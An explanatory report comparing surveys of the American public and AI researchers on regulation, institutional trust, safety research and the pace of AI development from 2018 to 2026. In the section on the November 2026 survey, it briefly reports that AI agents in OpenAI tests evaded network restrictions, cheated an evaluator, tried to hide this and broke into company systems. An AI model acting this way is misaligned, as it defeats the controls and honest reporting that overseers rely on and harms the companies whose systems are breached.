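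People's answers can also change while their preferences stay the same. Someone who wants regulation at a strictness level of 4 will worry about too much regulation if they expect the president to deliver 6, and about too little if they expect 2. A change in Pew's figures after an election might therefore reflect only what people expected the new president to do.

A survey of elected officials shows how loosely support for regulation in general can be tied to support for particular rules. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and another 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Yet the team found no statistically significant change in support for any of the specific policies on its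 list. (Each official rated only five of the fifteen, so the survey could easily have missed small changes.)

Support also varied widely by policy. Among the officials, 80% thought stricter data privacy rules would be beneficial, and 72% said the same of rules to ensure that AI is safe, robust and fair. But more of them opposed than supported a ban on police use of facial recognition, and 58% rejected a universal basic income as a response to AI. If Pew had given adults and experts a similar list, it might have found policies on which they differed by much more than two points.

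### Technology experts in the MITRE-Harris poll

Another pair of surveys found majority support for regulation among both the public and people with technical jobs. The Harris Poll surveyed 2,050 American adults online for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The survey ran from 3 to 7 November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. MITRE (2023) compared the results with a separate survey of 200 "tech experts". It found that 82% of the public and 91% of the tech experts agreed that AI "should be regulated to ensure adequate consumer protection".

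The tech experts were people who worked in technology, followed the subject, read about it, went to conferences and belonged to professional associations. They didn't have to work on AI or publish research on it. The report doesn't give the date of their survey or the method of recruitment. The poll is therefore very weak evidence of what AI researchers think, though it is some evidence of the views of technically minded people.

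As in Pew's surveys, the experts trusted AI much more than the public did. Among the experts, 79% were willing to rely on AI for everyday tasks and 66% considered current AI safe and secure, compared with 48% of the public on both questions. The experts were also more comfortable with government agencies using AI to make decisions that directly affected them (65% to 37%).

The nine-point gap on regulation is larger than chance would normally produce, even with only 200 experts, but it may not mean that the experts were keener on regulation. MITRE published both groups' answers to eight statements, and the experts agreed more often with all eight, including statements in favour of AI and one expressing concern about deepfakes. The gap was smallest on regulation. The experts may just have been readier to agree with statements about AI, perhaps because they had thought about the subject more.

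The wording also made it easy to agree. Few people object to "adequate" consumer protection, and a respondent who thought existing consumer law was adequate could have agreed without wanting new rules. The 82% and 91% are therefore much weaker evidence than Pew's forced-choice figures.

MITRE surveyed the public again in July 2023, with 2,063 adults. Only 39% considered AI safe and secure, nine points fewer than in November 2022, according to MITRE's *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023). The gap between the public and the tech experts may therefore have widened since the 2022 comparison.

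### US voters and AI experts on large-scale risks

A third comparison, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024), also found agreement on regulation and disagreement about AI itself. The study, cited by Hatz and colleagues, compared US voters' and AI experts' views on how likely various large-scale risks from AI were, how serious their effects would be, and how society should govern the technology.

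Voters thought the risks were more likely and more serious than experts did. This fits Pew's finding that adults were more likely than experts to expect major harm to humans. Yet voters and experts both favoured regulating AI, and preferred international oversight to leaving AI to national governments or companies. Pew's question on regulation mentioned only the US government, so it couldn't have measured this preference.

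Voters wanted slower AI development than experts did, though the experts may also have wanted some slowing. Agreement on regulation therefore doesn't imply agreement on how fast AI should advance.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that governments would probably ease the most concern by addressing every class of large-scale risk, rather than choosing between immediate and long-term dangers. This seems sensible if people support regulation for different reasons, though such a broad law may be harder to pass.

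### What Pew has asked since

In June 2025, Pew asked 5,023 adults a question it had used before: whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI in daily life. According to Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. In August 2024, 51% of all adults had said the same, so the public's overall mood had probably changed little.

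Pew's Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that runs a podcast, that 95% of adults had now heard at least a little about AI, up from 93% in August 2024.

In March 2025, Pew asked 3,605 adults for their views on regulating AI effectively. Like the June survey, this one included only Pew's panel of the general public, so neither can show whether experts still worry about weak regulation as much as they did in 2024, or whether the two groups' answers have diverged under a different president.

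## The first comparison, 2018 and 2019: whom each group trusted to govern AI

The first comparison of the two groups' views on governing AI comes from two surveys in 2018 and 2019 and is now mainly of historical interest. ChatGPT didn't exist yet, and the pollsters could still describe OpenAI, which later released it, as a non-profit. They asked a lot about trust and little about particular policies. The public had the most confidence in the US military and university researchers. AI researchers trusted international and scientific organisations far more than the public did, and trusted the military very little.

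### What the public supported in 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 through YouGov, a polling firm that selects people from its own online panel to match the population. 82% agreed that AI or robots require "careful management", while 6% disagreed. A random third of the sample read a statement about AI, another third read one about robots, and the rest read one about both, but the wording made almost no difference to the answers.

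Like the statement in MITRE's poll, this one was easy to agree with. It also didn't specify who should do the managing, so someone who wanted companies to regulate themselves could agree. The statement came from a 2017 European Union survey, in which 88% of Europeans agreed with it.

More Americans supported developing AI in general (41%) than opposed it (22%). Before answering, respondents read a short definition of AI and five current uses of it, drawn from a list that included blocking spam and diagnosing skin cancer. Most uses on the list were harmless or helpful, which may have raised support a little.

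Opinion was more evenly divided on high-level machine intelligence. Zhang and Dafoe defined this as machines that can perform "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median human at each task. They told people to ignore tasks that law or culture reserves for humans, such as serving on a jury.

| Developing... | Support | Oppose | Neither | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
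| AI | 41% | 22% | 28% | 10% |
| High-level machine intelligence | 31% | 27% | 29% | 12% |

Only 8% strongly supported developing high-level machine intelligence, and 11% strongly opposed it. Supporters slightly outnumbered opponents overall, but opponents felt slightly more strongly, so the average answer was close to neutral, at about 0.01 on a scale from -2 to 2.

Support was highest among people with household incomes above $100,000 (47%, compared with 24% of those with incomes below $30,000) and people with experience of computer science or programming (45%, compared with 23% of those without). Men were also more supportive than women (39% to 25%). All three differences remained when Zhang and Dafoe took people's other characteristics into account. Since most AI researchers are men who can program, these results suggest that researchers would have been more supportive than the public,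 but the 2019 survey of researchers includes no published question that could confirm this.

These figures are the earliest evidence in this comparison on encouraging advanced AI, but they measure support for developing it rather than for government funding. The survey's question about military AI came closer to measuring support for funding. Among people who had read only a brief introduction to the subject, 49% agreed that the US should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made an arms race worse, and 14% disagreed. Almost as many agreed that the US should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of such a race. Across the whole sample, people who wanted more military investment were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation.

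### Expectations about high-level machine intelligence

In the 2018 survey, more of the public thought high-level machine intelligence would be bad for humanity in the long run (34%) than thought it would be good (27%). The 34% includes 12% who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". Only 27% opposed developing it, so at least about 7% of the public must have expected harm without opposing development. Some of them may have thought it was coming anyway.

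Researchers were more optimistic in 2019. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, which covers other questions from the same survey of researchers, their median probabilities were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 27% for one that was good on balance, 10% for one that was bad on balance and 2% for an extremely bad one.

The public's 12% and the researchers' 2% can't be compared directly, because the first is the share of people who said they expected the worst outcome and the second is a probability. A researcher who thought extinction had a 10% chance would have chosen a milder answer in the public survey. But researchers were probably still more optimistic overall, since they gave much more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones, while the public leaned towards bad ones.

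The public also expected the technology much sooner. The median American gave it a 54% chance of existing by 2028, while the researchers' combined forecast, which used a very similar definition, reached 50% only in 2060. People may well be warier of a technology they expect within ten years than of one they expect in forty, so the different forecasts could explain part of the difference in attitudes.

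### The 2019 survey of researchers

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, e-mailed 3,030 people in September and October 2019. Most had published at one of two leading conferences on machine learning in 2018, and the rest had taken part in a similar survey in 2016. Of those invited, 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions. (*Forecasting AI Progress* gives 20% for the same survey, apparently because it counts the people from 2016 separately.)

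The researchers who replied were more junior than those who didn't. A third of them were PhD students, compared with a fifth of a sample of non-respondents, and 80% worked in academia, compared with 68% of the sample. This probably had little effect on the results about trust, because the team found no significant link between whether researchers worked in academia or industry and how much they trusted institutions.

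Of the 284 researchers who answered the question on AI safety research, 68% thought it should have a higher priority, up from 47% in the 2016 survey. Another 24% thought its priority was about right, and 5% wanted it lower. The team defined safety research broadly as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. The 2016 definition excluded work whose main purpose was to make AI more capable, which may explain some of the increase.

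Researchers can want more safety research without wanting safety laws, and some might favour it partly because it brings in grants. 59% agreed that research institutions should review the ethical implications of potentially harmful work before publishing it, while about a third disagreed. This is better evidence of willingness to accept limits, because such a review could lead to parts of a paper being withheld, a real setback for a researcher. However, the rule would come from the institution, not the government.

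### Thirteen problems for companies and governments

Zhang and Dafoe also helped run the researchers' survey, and the team reused questions from the public survey. In both surveys, each person saw five of thirteen problems and rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage each one carefully, from 0 ("not at all important") to 3 ("very important").

The two groups gave similar ratings to most of the problems. Data privacy scored 2.55 among researchers and 2.62 among the public, and the safety of self-driving vehicles scored 2.58 and 2.56. The public was more concerned than researchers about bias in hiring (2.54 versus 2.18) and about people who lose their jobs to automation (2.50 versus 2.27). Researchers were slightly more concerned about critical failures of AI systems (2.57 versus 2.47).

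The largest gap by far was on competition between the US and China, which the public scored at 2.52 and researchers at 1.77. Differences in wording may explain much of it. Researchers read only a short phrase about "reducing risks from US-China competition over AI", while the public read a much more urgent-sounding paragraph about an arms race that might end in catastrophic accidents with cyber and nuclear weapons.

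Neither survey included a question about whether governments should ban or slow the development of advanced AI. The closest question was about lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human control. Both groups took this problem seriously, but the wording again differed. The public rated the importance of banning the use of these weapons (2.58), while researchers rated the importance of treaties to prevent their misuse (2.47).

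### Trust in each institution

AI researchers rated how much they would trust various organisations to act in the public's best interests if those organisations could strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI. The scale was 0 ("no trust at all"), 1 ("not too much"), 2 ("a fair amount") and 3 ("a great deal of trust"). The public used almost the same scale.

| Institution | US public | All researchers | Researchers working in the US |
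|---|---|---|---|
| US military | 1.56 | – | 0.73 |
| University researchers | 1.56 | – | – |
| Scientific associations | 1.35 | 2.12 | 2.09 |
| Partnership on AI | 1.35 | 1.89 | 1.86 |
| International research body | 1.27 | 2.08 | 1.96 |
| United Nations (UN) | 1.06 | 1.74 | 1.77 |
| US government | 1.05 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| Microsoft | 1.24 | 1.43 | 1.56 |
| Google | 1.20 | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| Apple | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
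| Amazon | 1.24 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Facebook | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The Partnership on AI is an association of technology companies, academics and civil society groups. The "international research body" would be an AI equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

Even the groups the public trusted most drew only moderate confidence. A score of 1.56 is about halfway between "not too much" confidence and "a fair amount", and about half of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military (49%) and in university researchers (50%).

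The widest gap was over the US military, which researchers working in the US scored 0.83 points lower than the public did, with a margin of error of about 0.2. Researchers in other countries gave their own militaries a similarly low score of 0.83. Researchers scored the UN 0.71 points higher than the public did, with about the same margin of error. They also trusted the European Union (1.98), which the public survey didn't list separately.

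The researchers' distrust of militaries fits their answers about military research. Among them, 74% opposed colleagues in their country working on lethal autonomous weapons for its military, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to if their own organisation took up such work. They were more favourable to work on military logistics, such as storing and transporting food and weapons, which 44% supported and 14% opposed.

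Researchers working in the US and the public trusted the US government about equally, scoring it 1.11 and 1.05, a difference well within the margin of error. Facebook came last among the American companies in both surveys. The public survey took place about two months after Facebook's chief executive testified to Congress about the misuse of users' data by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, but a small pilot survey in 2017 had already found unusually low trust in Facebook.

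### Whether the gaps are real

Differences in the wording of the trust questions favor the military. The public rated the military and university researchers on *developing* AI in the public's interest, while the public's other scores in the table are for *managing* its development and use. Institutions rated on both usually scored 0.1 to 0.15 points higher on developing. Subtracting that much from the military's score would still leave it well above the UN's.

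Nationality, a more obvious explanation, does not seem to account for the difference on its own. Americans might be expected to trust the US military more than foreigners do, and only about a quarter of the researchers had a first degree from North America. But those with a first degree from the US gave the UN 1.73 and the US military 0.92, which is much closer to their foreign colleagues' scores than to the American public's. Only about twenty of them rated each institution, so their scores are imprecise, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

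The surveys were also 15 months apart, and opinions of an institution can change quickly after a scandal or an election. OpenAI announced in March 2019, between the two surveys, that it would become a "capped-profit" company, so the public's score for it (1.44) and the researchers' score (1.50) are in effect for two different kinds of organisation. It is harder to think of anything in those months that would have pushed the two groups so far apart on both the military and the UN.

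Researchers may trust scientific associations partly because the members are people like themselves. The example in the question was the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and many of the researchers presumably belonged to it. About a fifth of the public answered "don't know" for such associations, so the public's lower score for them reflects unfamiliarity as well as doubt.

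### How trust affects support for regulation

People can want strict rules but distrust whoever would write them, so some who say AI needs regulation may still oppose an actual bill.

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) cites two earlier studies that link trust to support for government regulation. Aghion and colleagues (2010) found that people who trust others less tend to want more government regulation, even where they see the government as corrupt. Pitlik and Kouba (2015) found that people prefer government regulation when they trust the government more than they trust large companies.

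In 2018, more Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in "tech companies" to manage AI (41%) than in the federal government (26%). If Pitlik and Kouba are right, this difference should have weakened support for government regulation. The effect may have been smaller by 2024, when Pew found about equally low confidence in companies and the government, though it asked different questions.

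People who distrust AI companies or other institutions don't necessarily oppose AI. Studies of genetically modified food have found that people who distrust scientists and regulators are less willing to accept it. But when Zhang and Dafoe tested whether trust in companies, the US government or international bodies predicted support for developing AI, they found almost no relationship. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and it didn't directly test support for regulation.

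Trust probably matters most for the choice of regulator. Researchers might favor the same safety rules more if an international scientific body enforced them, while the public might prefer enforcement by an American institution. In a 2018 Brookings Institution survey that Zhang and Dafoe cite, however, half of the American respondents didn't know or wouldn't say who should decide how AI systems are designed and used. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later found that US voters preferred international oversight of AI to national oversight, which seems at odds with the public's low trust in the UN. Both results could be right, since a person can believe that AI needs international rules and doubt that the UN would enforce them well.

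## What AI researchers say about safety, pace and slowing down, 2022 to 2026

Several teams have surveyed AI researchers since 2022 without asking the American public the same questions. Their results can't directly measure the gap between the two groups, but they show how fast researchers think AI should advance, which the matched surveys mostly left out. Most researchers have wanted more safety research throughout this period. They were fairly evenly divided on pace in 2023, but may have become more cautious since. In November 2026, a news article reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI.

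### Safety research and pace in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, surveyed 738 researchers in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. The 2022 respondents had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. The 2023 survey added three conferences and a journal, but researchers from the new venues gave similar answers to the rest. Both surveys are now mainly of historical interest because the respondents were judging much weaker systems than today's.

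In 2023, 70% of those who answered the question thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. That was slightly more than in 2022 and close to the 68% in the separate 2019 survey of researchers. AI Impacts defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than at making it more capable. Its examples included making algorithms easier to interpret and studying threats to human survival. Some respondents also saw an example about reducing bias, but they answered much like everyone else.

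Researchers agreed much less about pace. AI Impacts asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future".

| Preferred rate of AI progress | Researchers, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Respondents were told to assume that any change in pace would affect all projects equally, so a cautious company or country would not fall behind its rivals. Even so, only 35% overall preferred slower progress, while 38% preferred faster. Very few wanted a drastic slowdown.

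The question was about people's hopes, so someone might prefer slower progress and still oppose every law that could bring it about. "Current speed" also meant the speed in 2023. Progress has since accelerated, so a researcher who chose it then might now answer "slower" without having changed their mind.

### Why more safety research doesn't mean more regulation

Unlike regulation, funding for safety research places no requirements or limits on what companies build. A government could double its grants for this research without delaying any models. Companies could also expand the research themselves by moving staff between teams.

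The 70% of researchers who told AI Impacts they wanted more safety research may have had opposite reasons. Some might hope that better techniques will make strict rules unnecessary, while others might want strict rules but think that regulators can't require a safety test until a reliable one exists.

The answers on pace suggest that many researchers wanted more safety research but not slower progress. Only 35% of researchers preferred slower progress, so if the people who answered the two questions had similar views, at least half of those who wanted more safety research did not prefer it.

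AI Impacts asked researchers about the alignment problem, in which an advanced AI does exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. Over half (54%) called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but respondents as a group did not generally think working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

In 2023, 55% of researchers surveyed thought that people's concerns about future risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Researchers who believe this may support safety research but still oppose laws that respond to public alarm.

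### What worries researchers most

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team chose an open question because it thought that asking for the probability of a catastrophe treated researchers as forecasters and hid the variety of their concerns.

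The team collected the names of 165,226 authors from AI papers posted to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. It e-mailed a random 99,516 of them in June and July 2024 and offered no payment. The archive includes papers by people who apply AI in other sciences or study its effects on society, so this group is broader than the people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and a quarter of those who named a country worked in the US.

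O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% of those invited finished it, and the analysis covers 4.3% (4,260 people). The large sample doesn't make up for the low response rate.

The researchers' worries varied widely. The team sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories and could put an answer in up to three of them. Some of the results were:

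| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Regulation (too little, too much or bad) | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Speed of development | 1.6% |
| Progress slowing down | 1.0% |

Existential risk here means the danger that advanced AI could cause human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe. The 3.4% for existential risk depends partly on how the team categorized answers. The team put answers about superintelligence under "advanced AI" (2.0%), general fears that AI was unsafe under "safety" (1.6%), and fears that people would lose control over their lives under "disempowerment" (1.0%). Adding these and "alignment and control" to existential risk gives 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category. That is still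 a small minority, but about as large as the share who named malicious use, the most common worry in the table.

The low figure also doesn't show that the other researchers dismissed the danger. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 for the probability that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or more. The two results are compatible, just as many people think they have a real chance of dying in a car accident but few would name it as their biggest worry. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's short account of the survey behind the low figure, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers "Our survey suggests not". This goes too far, because a question that allows only one answer can't show what else people are concerned about.

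In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The examples of such outcomes were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A severe cyberattack might cause losses that large without killing anyone, so a 10% chance of catastrophe doesn't mean a 10% chance of mass death. Because the panel was selected, its estimates don't show how common these views are among AI researchers.

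### Benefits, harms and the British public

O'Donovan and colleagues reused some questions from a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, which let them compare researchers with the British public.

| View | AI researchers, 2024 | UK public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% | 57% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI won't have a positive effect on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

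The comparison is between researchers from 92 countries and people in the UK, but nationality probably isn't the main explanation for the difference, because researchers working in the UK gave broadly similar answers to other researchers. The figures don't directly measure American views, but they resemble the large gap Pew found between American adults and AI experts on whether AI would benefit them.

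The two groups were closer on the possible harms. Given a list, both most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact.

Many researchers see both large benefits and large risks in AI, so their optimism is a poor guide to whether they think it is safe. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with the public. They classed 41% of the scientists and 21% of the public as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. They classed another 21% of the scientists and 4% of the public as simply positive.

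The UCL team concludes that "distance lends enchantment". The idea comes from earlier research suggesting that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step away, who see the results but not the problems behind them. This survey is weak evidence for the idea, though it may well be true of AI. The researchers were far more enthusiastic than the public, who are further away. On at least one policy question, about the data companies use to train AI, 5% of researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the British public. A better test would compare researchers with executives, investors and commentators, whose confident views the team seems to have had in mind.

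One of the few survey questions about restricting companies concerned training data. A quarter of researchers thought AI companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available text or images. More than 65% wanted some limit, close to the 64% of practitioners who opposed unrestricted training in Loakman and Lin's much smaller survey. Support for requiring the creator's explicit permission was 47% among academic researchers, 43% among industry researchers and 37% among the British public. Excluding "don't know" answers, the public's figure rises to about 49%, almost the same as the academics'.

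Two-thirds of the researchers also agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. They may have meant moral responsibility, though, rather than a law that would let victims sue.

### When to build more powerful AI

Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten of the researchers in the UCL survey disagreed in 2024 that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. Those who disagreed didn't necessarily support a slowdown, because "as quickly as possible" is an extreme position that someone happy with the pace of 2024 could easily reject.

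The UCL survey also asked researchers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, and 51% thought it was, while 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, which usually means AI that can match or outperform people at most mental tasks. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who disagreed to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% compared with 1%). A survey that finds researchers taking AGI more seriously therefore doesn't show which policies they want.

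In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, also cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. The wording favoured the first option, because hardly anyone supports unacceptable risks.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offered a better range of options. Field e-mailed about 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and 111 (about 10%) replied. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and asked when "we" should build it.

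| When to build AGI | Respondents |
|---|---|
| As fast as possible | 23% |
| Soon, but not as fast as possible | 28% |
| Eventually, but not soon | 42% |
| Never | 7% |

Respondents were split almost evenly between building AGI soon or as fast as possible (51%) and building it later or never (49%). Only 7% chose an answer that would imply a permanent ban. "Eventually, but not soon" is harder to translate into policy because it depends on when the respondent expects AGI. Someone who expects it in thirty years could choose that answer without wanting any slowdown, while someone who expects it in three years would have to want a drastic change. The fastest option in Field's survey referred to "more powerful and more general systems" rather than AGI, which may have made it slightly easier to accept.

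Most respondents took safety seriously, but many weren't alarmed. Although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least 20% must have agreed with both, and they could have thought the danger was real but exaggerated. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

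Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. He found that 63% of respondents had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think that others overstate the risks, but the correlation was weak (-0.23). Respondents also read one of four short passages, three of which warned about advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed. The warnings would probably have had more effect if unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test of this.

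### Frontier companies and universities

Surveys that reach mostly academics can miss the people building frontier AI. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, and nine were academics. The rest came from other companies and non-profit organisations.

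The interviews were about AI that does AI research. If such systems could design better successors, which then designed even better ones, progress might become very fast and no longer need people. Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This proportion can't be applied to researchers in general, because the team looked for people who had worked on the subject and asked some of them to recommend others.

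Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Company researchers discussed automated AI research regularly and with their managers' encouragement, but one academic said that raising it at a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

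One former company researcher thought that insiders took rapid progress seriously because they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join frontier companies, and those companies have a financial interest in impressing investors. The interviews can't show how much of insiders' views comes from better information, self-selection or self-interest.

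Participants disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments when an AI system crosses them. Even supporters saw that precise limits, such as a benchmark score, are easy to check but may not correspond to the danger, while vague ones, such as "autonomous self-improvement", describe the danger but are hard to enforce. One participant added that a limit could prevent useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late.

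Almost all the participants favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits. The most common suggestions included compulsory reports on how far companies had automated their research and more outside scrutiny of models that companies use only internally. Compulsory reporting is a form of regulation, so someone who opposes fixed limits can still support regulation. A survey that offered only a ban or no new rules would not have captured some of these researchers' views.

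The academics' scepticism may have weakened since. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic who attended an AI safety meeting that October, traces academic caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for promising too much. According to the essay, academics are still somewhat more cautious about predictions, but it is now very hard to find a task they confidently expect to remain beyond AI for long. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the 2025 divide between universities and companies may not have lasted until late 2026.

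### The survey reported in November 2026

On 7 November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported the newest evidence, a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. According to the article's summary, concern about pace "is no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners".

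The summary gives no sample size, response rate or question wording. It doesn't separate researchers who want to slow down from those who want to stop, or mention any question about bans or regulation. This makes the figure much harder to interpret than the earlier ones.

| Survey | Question | More cautious answers | Less cautious answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Rate of progress that would make you most optimistic | 35% slower | 38% faster |
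| UCL, 2024 | AI should be developed as quickly as possible | about 40% disagree | 29% agree |
| Field, 2025 | When we should build AGI | 49% not soon or never | 51% soon or as fast as possible |
| Reported by Sandle, 2026 | Slowing or stopping frontier AI | more than half in favour | not given |

The table can't establish that caution has grown steadily, because it compares four different questions put to four different samples. The 2023 question is the closest match to the new one. If both samples were representative, support for a slower pace would have risen from about a third to more than half in three years. That would be a large change, but believable given how much AI has changed.

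The choice of respondents could explain much of the difference. In Field's survey, 49% of academics but 75% of the ten AI safety researchers wanted AGI later or never. A sample split equally between these two groups would show 62% wanting AGI later or never, even if nobody had changed their mind. A survey about catastrophic risk could unintentionally attract a disproportionate number of safety researchers, especially if the invitation mentioned the subject.

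How the majority divides between slowing and stopping also matters. If the total were 55%, it might be 50% who wanted to slow down and 5% who wanted to stop, which would resemble the 2023 results, when only 5% wanted much slower progress. But if it were 30% and 25%, a quarter of researchers would support something close to a ban, a much more radical position than any earlier survey of researchers has found.

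Researchers might also find it easier to support slowing frontier AI than AI in general. Only a few companies build frontier systems, so most academics could carry on with their own work, though those who rely on the newest models would lose something. Researchers might well answer differently if asked about slowing "AI research".

Recent events may have influenced the respondents. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. If the survey took place soon afterwards, some of the support for slowing down could be a reaction that fades. It could also last, if researchers regard these incidents as proof of something they had only suspected.

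If most researchers favored slowing down, they would agree with the public, at least on pace. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that figure from an October poll. But researchers could support a slowdown and still oppose a legal ban. In 2024, two-thirds of them opposed a ban on AI with subjective experience. They could also want companies to agree to slow down, without any new law.

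### What employees of AI companies asked for

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement on the pace of AI development. It has 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Nolan (2026) gave a slightly higher count in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* on 29 July, the day after the statement was published.

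The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that AI may soon automate AI research, that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control, and that society may need a way to gain time. The tools would presumably include a way to check that a rival had slowed down.

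International tools matter to the signatories because no company or country wants to slow down alone. Two companies might both prefer a slower race, but each will keep going at full speed if it expects to lose customers and staff by slowing down when the other doesn't. An employee can therefore work hard to make their company's models more capable and still sincerely support an agreement that would slow every company at once. The US government has used similar reasoning to reject a pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a Treasury official as saying "We can't pause", because China wouldn't.

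The signatories gave different reasons for signing. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Laura Weidinger was concerned about a "mindless race" without assurances that the technology would be safe and serve the public interest. Some signatories might want to use the tools as soon as they existed, and others only in an emergency. The statement doesn't show how many would support a slowdown today.

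The statement also can't show what share of AI researchers agree with it. If 15,000 employees could have signed, about 8% did. The other 92% might include people who never saw the statement, agreed but don't sign petitions, feared for their careers, or strongly disagreed. True support could be anywhere from 8% to nearly 100%. A survey with an 8% response rate would also miss most people's views, but it would record disagreement among those who replied, whereas a petition records only agreement. Many employees of AI companies also aren't researchers, so even a complete list of the employees who agree wouldn't show how many researchers do.

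Signing a public request about one's own industry takes more commitment than answering an anonymous survey, and the signatures of senior scientists show that this concern extends beyond outsiders and junior staff. The signatures are good evidence that a substantial number of insiders want the option to slow down, but very weak evidence about whether most do.

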